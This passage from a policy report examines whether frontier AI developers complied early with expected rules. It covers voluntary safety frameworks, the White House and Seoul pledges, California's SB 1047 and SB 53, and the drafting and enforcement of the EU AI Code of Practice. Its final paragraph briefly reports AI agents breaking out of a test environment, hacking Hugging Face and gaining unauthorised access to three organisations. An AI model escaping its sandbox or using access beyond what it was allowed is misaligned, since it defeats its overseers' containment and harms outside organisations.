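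To test this, the paper uses government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots, first in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. For each plot, the paper counts the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, since the birds can travel up to about 15 miles to find a new home. The counts ranged from 0 to 526. After adjustment for the age and type of the trees, the quality of the site and the kind of owner, plots with more colonies nearby were more likely to be harvested, and their trees were cut younger. The effect on the likelihood of harvest was statistically significant for the 10- and 15-mile counts but not for the 5-mile one. The paper suggests that some of the closest plots may already have been under restrictions that stopped their owners from cutting.

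Every owner was subject to the same Act, but some had much more reason to expect restrictions than others, so the design doesn't need a comparison group outside the law. It does assume that, without the threat of restrictions, plots near woodpeckers would have been cut at the same rate as similar plots elsewhere. If sawmills were closer to the colonies, for instance, owners there might have cut more for that reason alone.

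Other studies partly support the finding. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners close to known or perceived woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear-cut it. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found a response among industrial landowners but not among other private owners. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted rules that halved the required acreage, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who protected a base population. Owners had less to fear, which would explain why they stopped, although the change in policy may not have been the only cause.

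### Managers and proposed AI rules

Each of these studies had to estimate what people would have done if no rule had been pending. An experiment can create that comparison directly. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand US managers online. They randomly assigned managers to read about different proposed AI regulations, then asked about ethical issues and plans for adopting AI. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from the information rather than from the kind of manager who keeps up with regulation.

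Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and were less inclined to adopt AI. Cuéllar and colleagues found that these managers intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training employees to use AI or buying AI software. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between attention to ethics and the spread of AI.

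The experiment shows that the prospect of a rule can change what managers say they will do, but it can't show whether they did it. Managers give up nothing by saying in a survey that they plan to spend more on ethics, and they may guess which answer the researchers hope to hear. To change a real budget, they would also have to persuade colleagues with other priorities. Stated intentions also don't show when a company would act, which is the main question in a study of anticipation.

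The results are also a weak guide to the size of any reaction to a real bill. As with reactions to a signature, that depends on what people expected beforehand, and some of the managers may already have known about the proposals. The most important limitation is that the survey concerned companies deciding whether to use AI. A manager worried about regulation can put off buying software, but a company whose business is building frontier models can't avoid the rules so easily, so it has more reason to prepare for them or lobby against them.

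### Too few developers for these methods

The observational studies worked, to the extent they did, because they had many cases and countable outcomes. In the malpractice study, states also adopted caps in different years, which helped separate the effects of the caps from national changes in medicine. Even so, Malani and Reif report that all their estimates lost statistical significance with less than three years of data on each side of adoption, and SB 53 has been in force for only nine months.

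Perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier models. If a law covered three of six similar developers, and all three improved their practice more than any of the other three, even this perfect result would turn up by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. Actual laws don't divide developers this way, because the American and EU rules mostly cover the same large companies. The laws have different dates, but unlike with the staggered caps, there is no group of similar developers still waiting to be covered.

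Smaller developers are a doubtful substitute because large organisations may anticipate a rule in ways that small ones don't. Michael found that industrial landowners reacted to the woodpecker rules while other private owners did not. Comparing large developers by their exposure, such as how much of their revenue comes from Europe, would be closer to the woodpecker design, but a dozen companies are far fewer than the 1,199 forest plots in that study.

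Outcomes are also harder to count for AI. Chemical plants report releases in pounds, while two AI developers' evaluations may test different dangers in different ways. Researchers can count frameworks and system cards, but they have to read a new version to judge whether it is stricter. The GDPR study's method transfers best to AI. Researchers can use archived copies of a developer's framework to find roughly when a passage appeared, then compare its wording with the drafts and bills that were public at the time.

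## Voluntary frameworks and the vetoed California bill SB 1047

Developers began publishing safety frameworks well before the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act bound any of them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2025. During this period, the companies also made two rounds of promises to governments, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The veto is useful to researchers because it removed a specific legal threat partway through the period, so any companies preparing only for that bill should have stopped.

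### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing their models by attacking them (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding people who reported flaws and publishing a report on each significant new model. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

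The government presented the promises as a prelude to law. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which has the same expiry clause. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the promises as a bridge to government action and says an executive order was being prepared. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) had already presumed that the order would deal with similar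 issues.

Not everyone thought regulation was close. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might have turned to pledges because, with a split Congress, it could do little else. If companies agreed, they had little federal law to anticipate, and a pledge was an easy way to look responsible.

### The first frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level specifies a set of dangerous capabilities and the security and release safeguards that models with them need. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2 and committed to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

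Part of the policy comes straight from the White House commitments. Both documents include a promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", followed by a promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", and Anthropic wrote that it was acting in keeping with its commitments from earlier that year. The GDPR researchers looked for this kind of match in wording, and it ties those sentences firmly to the July pledge. The White House text has no counterpart to the commitment to pause, which more likely came from Anthropic's own thinking or from ARC Evals, now called METR. ARC Evals was developing the general idea of such policies and advised Anthropic on this one.

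OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the next eight months. The table lists the main publications alongside the rules and pledges of the time.

| Date | Framework | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | White House commitments two months old; EU still negotiating the AI Act |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
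| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | SB 1047 before the California Senate; Seoul summit four days away |
| June and July 2024 | Naver; Magic | SB 1047 before the Assembly |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | 16 days after the veto of SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI (draft); Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Paris summit; experts drafting the EU Code |
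| Early 2025 | NVIDIA | Experts drafting the EU Code |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their voluntary frameworks before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so neither company can have been preparing for that bill's text. They may still have expected some government to regulate them, but Abbring and van den Berg would not count that expectation as anticipation.

### Seoul and the rush before Paris

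On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a new round of promises, in which 16 companies agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The policy database AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. If they later changed their approach, they would tell the public why.

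On the day of the Seoul announcement, the California Senate passed SB 1047 and the Council of the European Union gave the AI Act its final approval. This timing makes the causes hard to separate, because a company that signed in Seoul could have been responding to the two governments' request, the newly approved EU law or the pending California bill.

Most of the 16 organisations that signed at Seoul met the basic requirement of publishing a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve developers that had published one, ten of them original signatories. It lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as original signatories that had not, and includes IBM and Samsung in neither group. More organisations signed later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).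 Stelling and colleagues name four of them, of which Magic and NVIDIA had published frameworks and 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

### How far companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored the 15 companies that signed up in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by 31 December 2024. Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

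The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which market forces encourage. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but is listed in the introduction among the companies that scored zero.

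A low score could reflect secrecy rather than a lack of effort, since only one of the eight promises was about publishing information. The average watermarking score was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically. Anthropic got no points for restricting access to model weights, despite the written promise in its 2023 policy.

The study is much less informative about whether the pledge changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The two-month gap is unlikely to explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The 33/50 programme raised the same problem. The study also has no measurement from before the pledge. The automated part of the search went back to the beginning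 of 2023, so a company could have received credit for something it did months before signing.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, perhaps six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. Such reports in early 2024 would have given later researchers a rough baseline, although the companies would have had an interest in claiming that their pledges mattered.

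At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers had also agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access.

The best evidence on the Seoul commitments is a study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would still have scored 54 percent.

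These scores depend on judgment. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta 5, partly because it considered more than the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

Some of the criteria closely match what companies promised in Seoul. The signatories had agreed to set checkable thresholds, but all twelve developers scored below 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. The signatories had also agreed to stop if they couldn't control a risk, but most frameworks leave that decision to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider". Companies had less trouble keeping their promise to publish on time.

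Some commitments also weakened. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In its August version, it made no firm commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind's third version no longer names the internal bodies that oversee the framework. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although both companies had promised in Seoul to explain such revisions. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length.

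xAI and Google DeepMind released the weaker versions of their frameworks in August and September 2025, as the AI Act's duties began to apply and SB 53 neared passage. SB 53 allows the state to fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. Weakening a framework for that reason would also be anticipation, but a researcher who only counted frameworks would miss it. The SaferAI study does not show that either company had this motive, and competition could have led to the same edits.

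### SB 1047 and the veto

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarises SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a frontier model, and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

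In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support SB 1047 if he amended it. The company wanted the law to hold developers liable for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred, and it objected to a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Amendments in August removed the division but kept a smaller board, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that regulation should come from the federal government.

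The lobbying makes anticipatory compliance harder to detect. A company has no reason to prepare for a clause it expects to have removed. If it persuades lawmakers to accept its own approach, it will appear to have complied early, even though the bill moved closer to what the company was already doing.

Audits and shutdown capability would be better signs of preparation for SB 1047 than a framework, since companies were already writing frameworks for other reasons. The published frameworks contain little evidence of preparation for audits. In SaferAI's study, only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews of compliance, and Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure. But the bill's audits would not have begun until 2026, so even a company that expected them had no need to mention them in 2024.

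Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where their capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to work out how to regulate. The group published its final report in June 2025, and the committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out its recommendations.

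A developer that read the veto message closely would therefore have considered a California law less likely but still possible. In the earlier cost example, preparing early is worthwhile if the chance of a law is above 25 percent, so a developer that lowered its estimate from 60 to 30 percent after the veto would have continued to prepare.

### What the explanations predict after the veto

If SB 1047 had been the only reason companies published frameworks, new ones should have stopped appearing in October 2024. Other explanations do not predict that stop.

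| Explanation | Prediction after the veto | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 alone | Few or no new frameworks | Seven more developers published by early 2025 |
| The Seoul deadline | Signatories publish around the Paris summit | Six published in February 2025, but other signatories never did |
| The AI Act and the drafting of its Code | Developers selling in Europe prepare, not necessarily in public | Several such developers published, but Mistral did not |
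| A second California bill | Large developers keep preparing | Consistent, but with no distinctive timing |
| Companies' own reasons | Publication spread over time | Fits 2023 and 2024 better than February 2025 |

The Seoul deadline best explains why companies published frameworks in February 2025, because neither the AI Act nor California law required one then. SB 53 already existed, but Wiener didn't add its framework requirement until July. The deadline also explains why G42 and South Korea's Naver published frameworks after signing in Seoul, although they had less reason than Meta or Google to worry about a California law.

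The deadline doesn't fully explain why companies were willing to publish. Mistral, Zhipu and several others had made the same pledge and still had no framework when SaferAI assessed the field. Mistral is French, so it faced the AI Act as directly as any developer. Its lack of a framework suggests that neither the pledge nor the approaching EU law was enough to make every company publish. This is only weak evidence against an EU effect, however, since a company could prepare for the Code without publishing anything.

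SB 1047 could still have been one of several causes of the frameworks published after its veto. The Paris summit came only about four and a half months after the veto, so some of the February frameworks may have been largely complete when Newsom acted. A company that has already written a framework loses little by publishing it. The bill was also moving through the legislature when companies signed in Seoul, and some may have agreed to a deadline partly to persuade lawmakers that a statute was unnecessary.

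The second version of Anthropic's policy appeared 16 days after the veto, but it is a poor test of the veto's effect. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy lists places where the company fell short of the first version. One set of evaluations, for example, ran three days past the three-month limit, which the new version extended to six months. Anthropic presented the change as a lesson from its first year under the policy, and it could hardly have written the whole revision in 16 days, so the longer limit is weak evidence that the company relaxed because the bill was vetoed.

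The threat of federal regulation also weakened before the Paris summit. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, after the White House commitments, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments. Six companies still published new frameworks in February 2025, which makes it harder to argue that fear of American law was their main motive.

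### Did the pledges cause the laws?

Companies may have made pledges to prepare for laws they expected or to head them off, or lawmakers may have copied practices that companies had already developed. Statements from the time give some support to both accounts.

The first account draws on the White House documents, which refer to binding obligations and include an expiry clause. But these documents are mainly evidence of what the government intended, since a company could sign without believing that Congress would act. Anthropic's first policy is better evidence, because in it the company wrote that it had designed its commitments partly in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. A

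 statement in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* is harder to interpret. The company welcomes the British government's support for such policies and says it would like all frontier developers to adopt them, then adds that "This motivated" its own policy. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's wish that others would follow.

The order of events supports the second account. Anthropic's policy came out five months before SB 1047, and Anthropic (2023) said it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers" and start a "race to the top" among developers. That statement doesn't show that the policy influenced lawmakers, and neither do Anthropic's own claims about its influence from 2026. The findings in SB 53 about existing industry practice are stronger evidence because they come from the legislature, but SB 1047 and the Seoul deadline could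 both have shaped that practice by 2025.

Both accounts can be true of different parts of the same policy. Anthropic took its promises on model weights from a pledge that the White House had sought, and its safety levels from work with ARC Evals. California later required large developers to publish thresholds and safeguards much like those in the companies' frameworks, but it did not adopt the commitment to pause. SB 1047 came closest, since it would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no equivalent, so no California law prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its commitment to pause in 2026.

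## The EU Code of Practice from first draft to enforcement

Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission were writing the Code of Practice while companies were finishing their frameworks for the Paris summit. A chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December and the third to 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July. Because the drafts were public, a developer that wanted to comply early could read roughly what the Code would require, and a researcher can compare a change in a company's policy with the text available at the time. But developers also commented on each draft and persuaded the experts to change parts of it, so some matches between the Code and company practice exist because the experts revised the Code.

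### External evaluation in four texts

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but does not specify who does the testing, so a European requirement to use outside evaluators could come only from the Code. SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. External evaluation is therefore a useful provision to follow through the Code's drafts.

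The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft, under which signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The AI Office or third-party evaluators could do this testing. According to the article, the Act did not provide for such external audits.

Microsoft (2025), in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to the second draft's provisions for giving evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing budget on request, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. It said the practice at the time was to give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality conditions. Google argued in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property, create bottlenecks and contradict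 the Act's risk-based approach.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless made the requirement more specific. It proposed that from 2 November 2025, before a model reached the market, independent assessors examine every systemic risk its provider had identified. A provider could skip this step if its model was safely derived from another model or was at least as safe as one already on the market. To use the second exemption, the provider had to show, among other things, that its model scored no higher than the existing one on tests of dangerous capabilities and had no additional abilities, such as handling a new type of input.

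The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed this draft for making it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. The German think tank interface also supported the requirement in its *Position Statement* (2025) but called it "fiercely contested". Those contesting it included industry bodies that considered external risk assessments burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

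Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked the experts to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it. The company pointed to Recital 114 of the Act, which lets providers choose internal or external testing, and argued that few qualified assessors existed. It proposed encouraging outside assessment only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available.

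The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), kept the requirement. According to METR's summary, signatories should also bring evaluators back at least every six months for their most capable models. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

| Text | What signatories had to do | Exemptions |
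|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient" independent testing before release | None in the passage on testing |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Give outside evaluators time, support, computing power and broad access on request | Easier for providers to exclude themselves than in the third draft |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Have outsiders assess every identified systemic risk before release, from November 2025 | Safely derived models; models as safe as one already on the market |
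| Final text, July 2025 | Use outside evaluators for each new model, then at least every six months for the most capable | Models as safe as an existing one; no qualified evaluator found |

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the last exemption, which addresses Microsoft's complaint about the shortage of assessors. The exemption for similarly safe models resembles another of Microsoft's conditions, but it was already in the third draft, before the company sent its April paper, so that paper can't have caused it. The Code left out Microsoft's remaining condition, so a company with an excellent in-house team still has to use outside assessors. The civil society groups therefore kept the requirement they wanted, and the companies got exemptions for some models.

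### Lobbying and access to the drafters

Companies also lobbied national governments, since the member states and the Commission would assess whether the finished Code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the German parliament's lobby register, the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) records that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the two papers to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Google's subsidiary registered its own project on the Code in *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, registered the aim of making independent testing compulsory in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für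 KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the largest companies of having privileged access. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

The drafters had already written in the third draft that the AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. They also reported 427 submissions to an opening consultation, and 354 and 336 responses to surveys on the first two drafts. The chairs' statement on the final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, likewise describes the drafters as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. These accounts counter the suspicion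 that companies wrote the Code, but they don't really address the charge about access. Oliver and colleagues list workshops for model providers among the consultations and mention no equivalent for civil society, though civil society groups could join the working groups and comment on every draft.

The evidence that providers influenced the text is stronger. In February, Microsoft asked the experts to drop twice-yearly reports on whether a company was following its framework and whether that framework was adequate. According to the third draft's notes, many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained about paperwork, so the drafters removed the assessment of whether companies followed their frameworks. They kept a yearly review of the framework's adequacy. The third draft also had no key performance indicators, which Google had criticised as distracting.

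The companies didn't win every argument. In April, Microsoft asked the experts to take harmful manipulation off the list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess. It argued that manipulation depends mainly on how someone builds a model into a product, so a developer can't measure it well in the model alone. Harmful manipulation remained on the final list.

Industry preferred the final text to the early drafts but still had complaints. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom wrote in *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* (2025) that the final Code was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but it still found the testing duties vague. Google said the final version "comes closer" to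 Europe's economic goals "than where it began", according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in March that the safeguards were considerably weaker than in the first draft. By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

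The lobbying record helps show which of the Code's duties are likely to change what companies do. A duty that companies persuaded drafters to soften until it matched their existing practice will probably change little. Duties that companies opposed but failed to remove, such as those on external evaluation and harmful manipulation, are more likely to have an effect, because the companies presumably expected them to be burdensome.

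### How much of the Code companies were already doing

In April 2025, a month after the third draft, Stelling, Yang and colleagues published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. Its lead author also led SaferAI's scoring of company frameworks. For each measure in the draft's sixteen safety and security commitments, the researchers collected relevant passages from frameworks, system cards and other public documents by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

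The researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They stressed that they were not judging whether anyone complied with the law. A relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it was matched to. For example, a company's statement that it "may" consult outside experts is relevant to external evaluation but doesn't commit the company to any. This helps explain why so many measures had matching passages even though SaferAI gave company frameworks such low scores.

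The Code and the companies' frameworks match closely partly because the Code codified existing practice. The third draft lists "industry best practice" among its sources, and the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the Code largely drew on companies' existing safety practices and international promises. Early compliance could also explain some of the match. Two drafts were already public when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published frameworks in February 2025, so any of them could have borrowed from the drafts.

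The same measure in the Code can codify one company's existing practice and cause another company to adopt it. Suppose one company invents a practice in 2023, the experts put it in the first draft in November 2024, and a second company reads the draft and adopts the practice in February 2025. A survey that April would find two companies with the practice, but it would find the same if the second company had copied the first without reading the draft.

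A survey of documents as they stood in spring 2025 has the same weakness as a baseline taken just before a law takes effect, because it may include changes companies had already made in anticipation. Dating each passage would help. A company could not have written a passage to match a draft's wording before the first draft came out on 14 November 2024, although it might still have expected the Act to require something similar. Later passages would need closer study, especially if they used an unusual phrase from a draft, as websites did with "data portability" before the GDPR deadline.

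### Framework revisions around the Code

Several companies revised their frameworks while the experts were drafting the Code or in the year after they finished.

| Date | Revision | Main change | Does the announcement name the Code or the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | New threshold for weapons risks; finer thresholds for AI that automates AI research | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Persuasion dropped from the tracked risks; reports on capabilities and safeguards added | No |
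| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Some threats from insiders excluded from a security standard | No |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | Threshold for harmful manipulation added | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Commitment to pause unilaterally withdrawn | Yes, as an example of governments requiring frameworks |

OpenAI's revision does not look like preparation for the Code. Its previous framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. In April 2025, a month after the third draft listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its usage rules. A company preparing for the Code would more likely have kept the category.

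It is less clear what led OpenAI to add new reports in the revision. Staff would write one on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before the company decided whether to release the model. The Code's third draft also required a report on each model. But Anthropic had introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024, a month before the first draft, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from Anthropic or thought of it independently.

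Anthropic's May 2025 change also went against the drafts. Under the third draft, signatories would protect unreleased model weights against insiders as well as outside attackers, and the final Code kept insiders in its minimum security goal. Anthropic narrowed the insider threats its own standard covered at that level. The company may have judged the stricter standard impractical, and nothing suggests it was aligning the policy with the EU.

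Google DeepMind's revision is the best candidate for an effect of the Code. On 22 September 2025, eight weeks after Google announced that it would sign the Code, the company added a threshold for models capable of harmful manipulation, using the Code's own term for the risk. An industry trend doesn't explain the addition well, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act counts manipulation as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had recently removed its nearest equivalent. Google had also complained during the drafting that the list of risks should include only those a developer can mitigate in the model itself, so adding manipulation would make sense if it had lost that argument and was following the Code.

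Google DeepMind's announcement attributes the threshold instead to the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people, a subject it had been publishing on since before the final Code. That research enabled the company to write such a threshold, but the Code may have prompted it to do so that September. Internal emails or testimony could show whether it did. Even if the Code was the cause, the duties already applied by then and only the fines were still to come.

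Google also removed its oversight bodies from the same version of its framework, even though the Code requires frameworks to set out who is responsible for managing risk. Google may have put those details in a separate document for the AI Office. If so, the public framework doesn't reliably show what the company did for the EU.

A company's failure to mention a law when it announces a policy is also weak evidence that the law played no part. The company may be trying to keep regulators from treating a voluntary policy as a legal filing. Companies can also present a policy they wanted anyway as responsible cooperation with government. OpenAI tried to use the Code outside the EU as well, proposing that California treat signing it as compliance with the state's own rules.

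### A reward for releasing early

Most of these revisions apply to all of a company's models, but the Act's duties depend on when each model went on sale. The Act gives companies extra time for models already on the market, so a company with a model nearly ready in July 2025 could gain two years by releasing it sooner.

The third draft contained another reward of this kind. A provider could skip external assessment if its new model was as safe as one already on the market. The older model normally needed to have completed the Code's risk process, but the draft waived this requirement for models released before 2 May 2025. An early release could therefore serve as a safety benchmark for later models without meeting the Code's standards.

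No public evidence shows that any company moved a release ahead of the cut-off to gain the extra two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both within a week after the cut-off. If the extra time had been worth much to either company, it would have had a strong reason to release a few days sooner. xAI released Grok 4 before the cut-off, in July, but competition is enough to explain that timing.

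The extra time was probably worth little because frontier models go out of date quickly. A developer would expect to replace a July 2025 model several times by August 2027, and each new model would need to comply on release. The exemption would be worth more if a company could treat later versions as updates to an old model. It also matters more to smaller providers, who replace their models less often.

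This rule's value to researchers outweighs the worry about the incentive, because it creates two groups of models from the same companies, on sale at the same time, with different legal duties. If a company published a fuller system card for a model from September 2025 than for one from June, the Act would be one possible reason, but newer models also tend to be more capable and may need more testing. If a company changed its procedures for every model at once, the comparison would show no difference, even if the Act had prompted the change.

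### From grace period to enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can request technical documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For the largest developers, 3 percent of turnover is far more than the $1 million per violation that California can seek.

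In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before EU authorities, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August. According to Mätzler, the Office now expected providers to have used the grace period to prepare their documentation and either sign the Code or comply in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the Act's safety duties.

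Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The second set is some of the best available evidence on how companies behaved during the grace period. Companies had been required to publish a summary for each new model since August 2025, and because summaries are public, a missing one is easy to spot. If all these companies had new models, they left a legal duty unmet for a year while they could not be fined. Those whose models were all on sale before August 2025, however, have until August 2027. The companies' names and their models' release dates would show how many were late, but the Commission has not identified the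 recipients of the safety requests, and Mondaq names none of the 30.

The Commission linked some of its questions to the summer's security incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI after one of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and to Anthropic after a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

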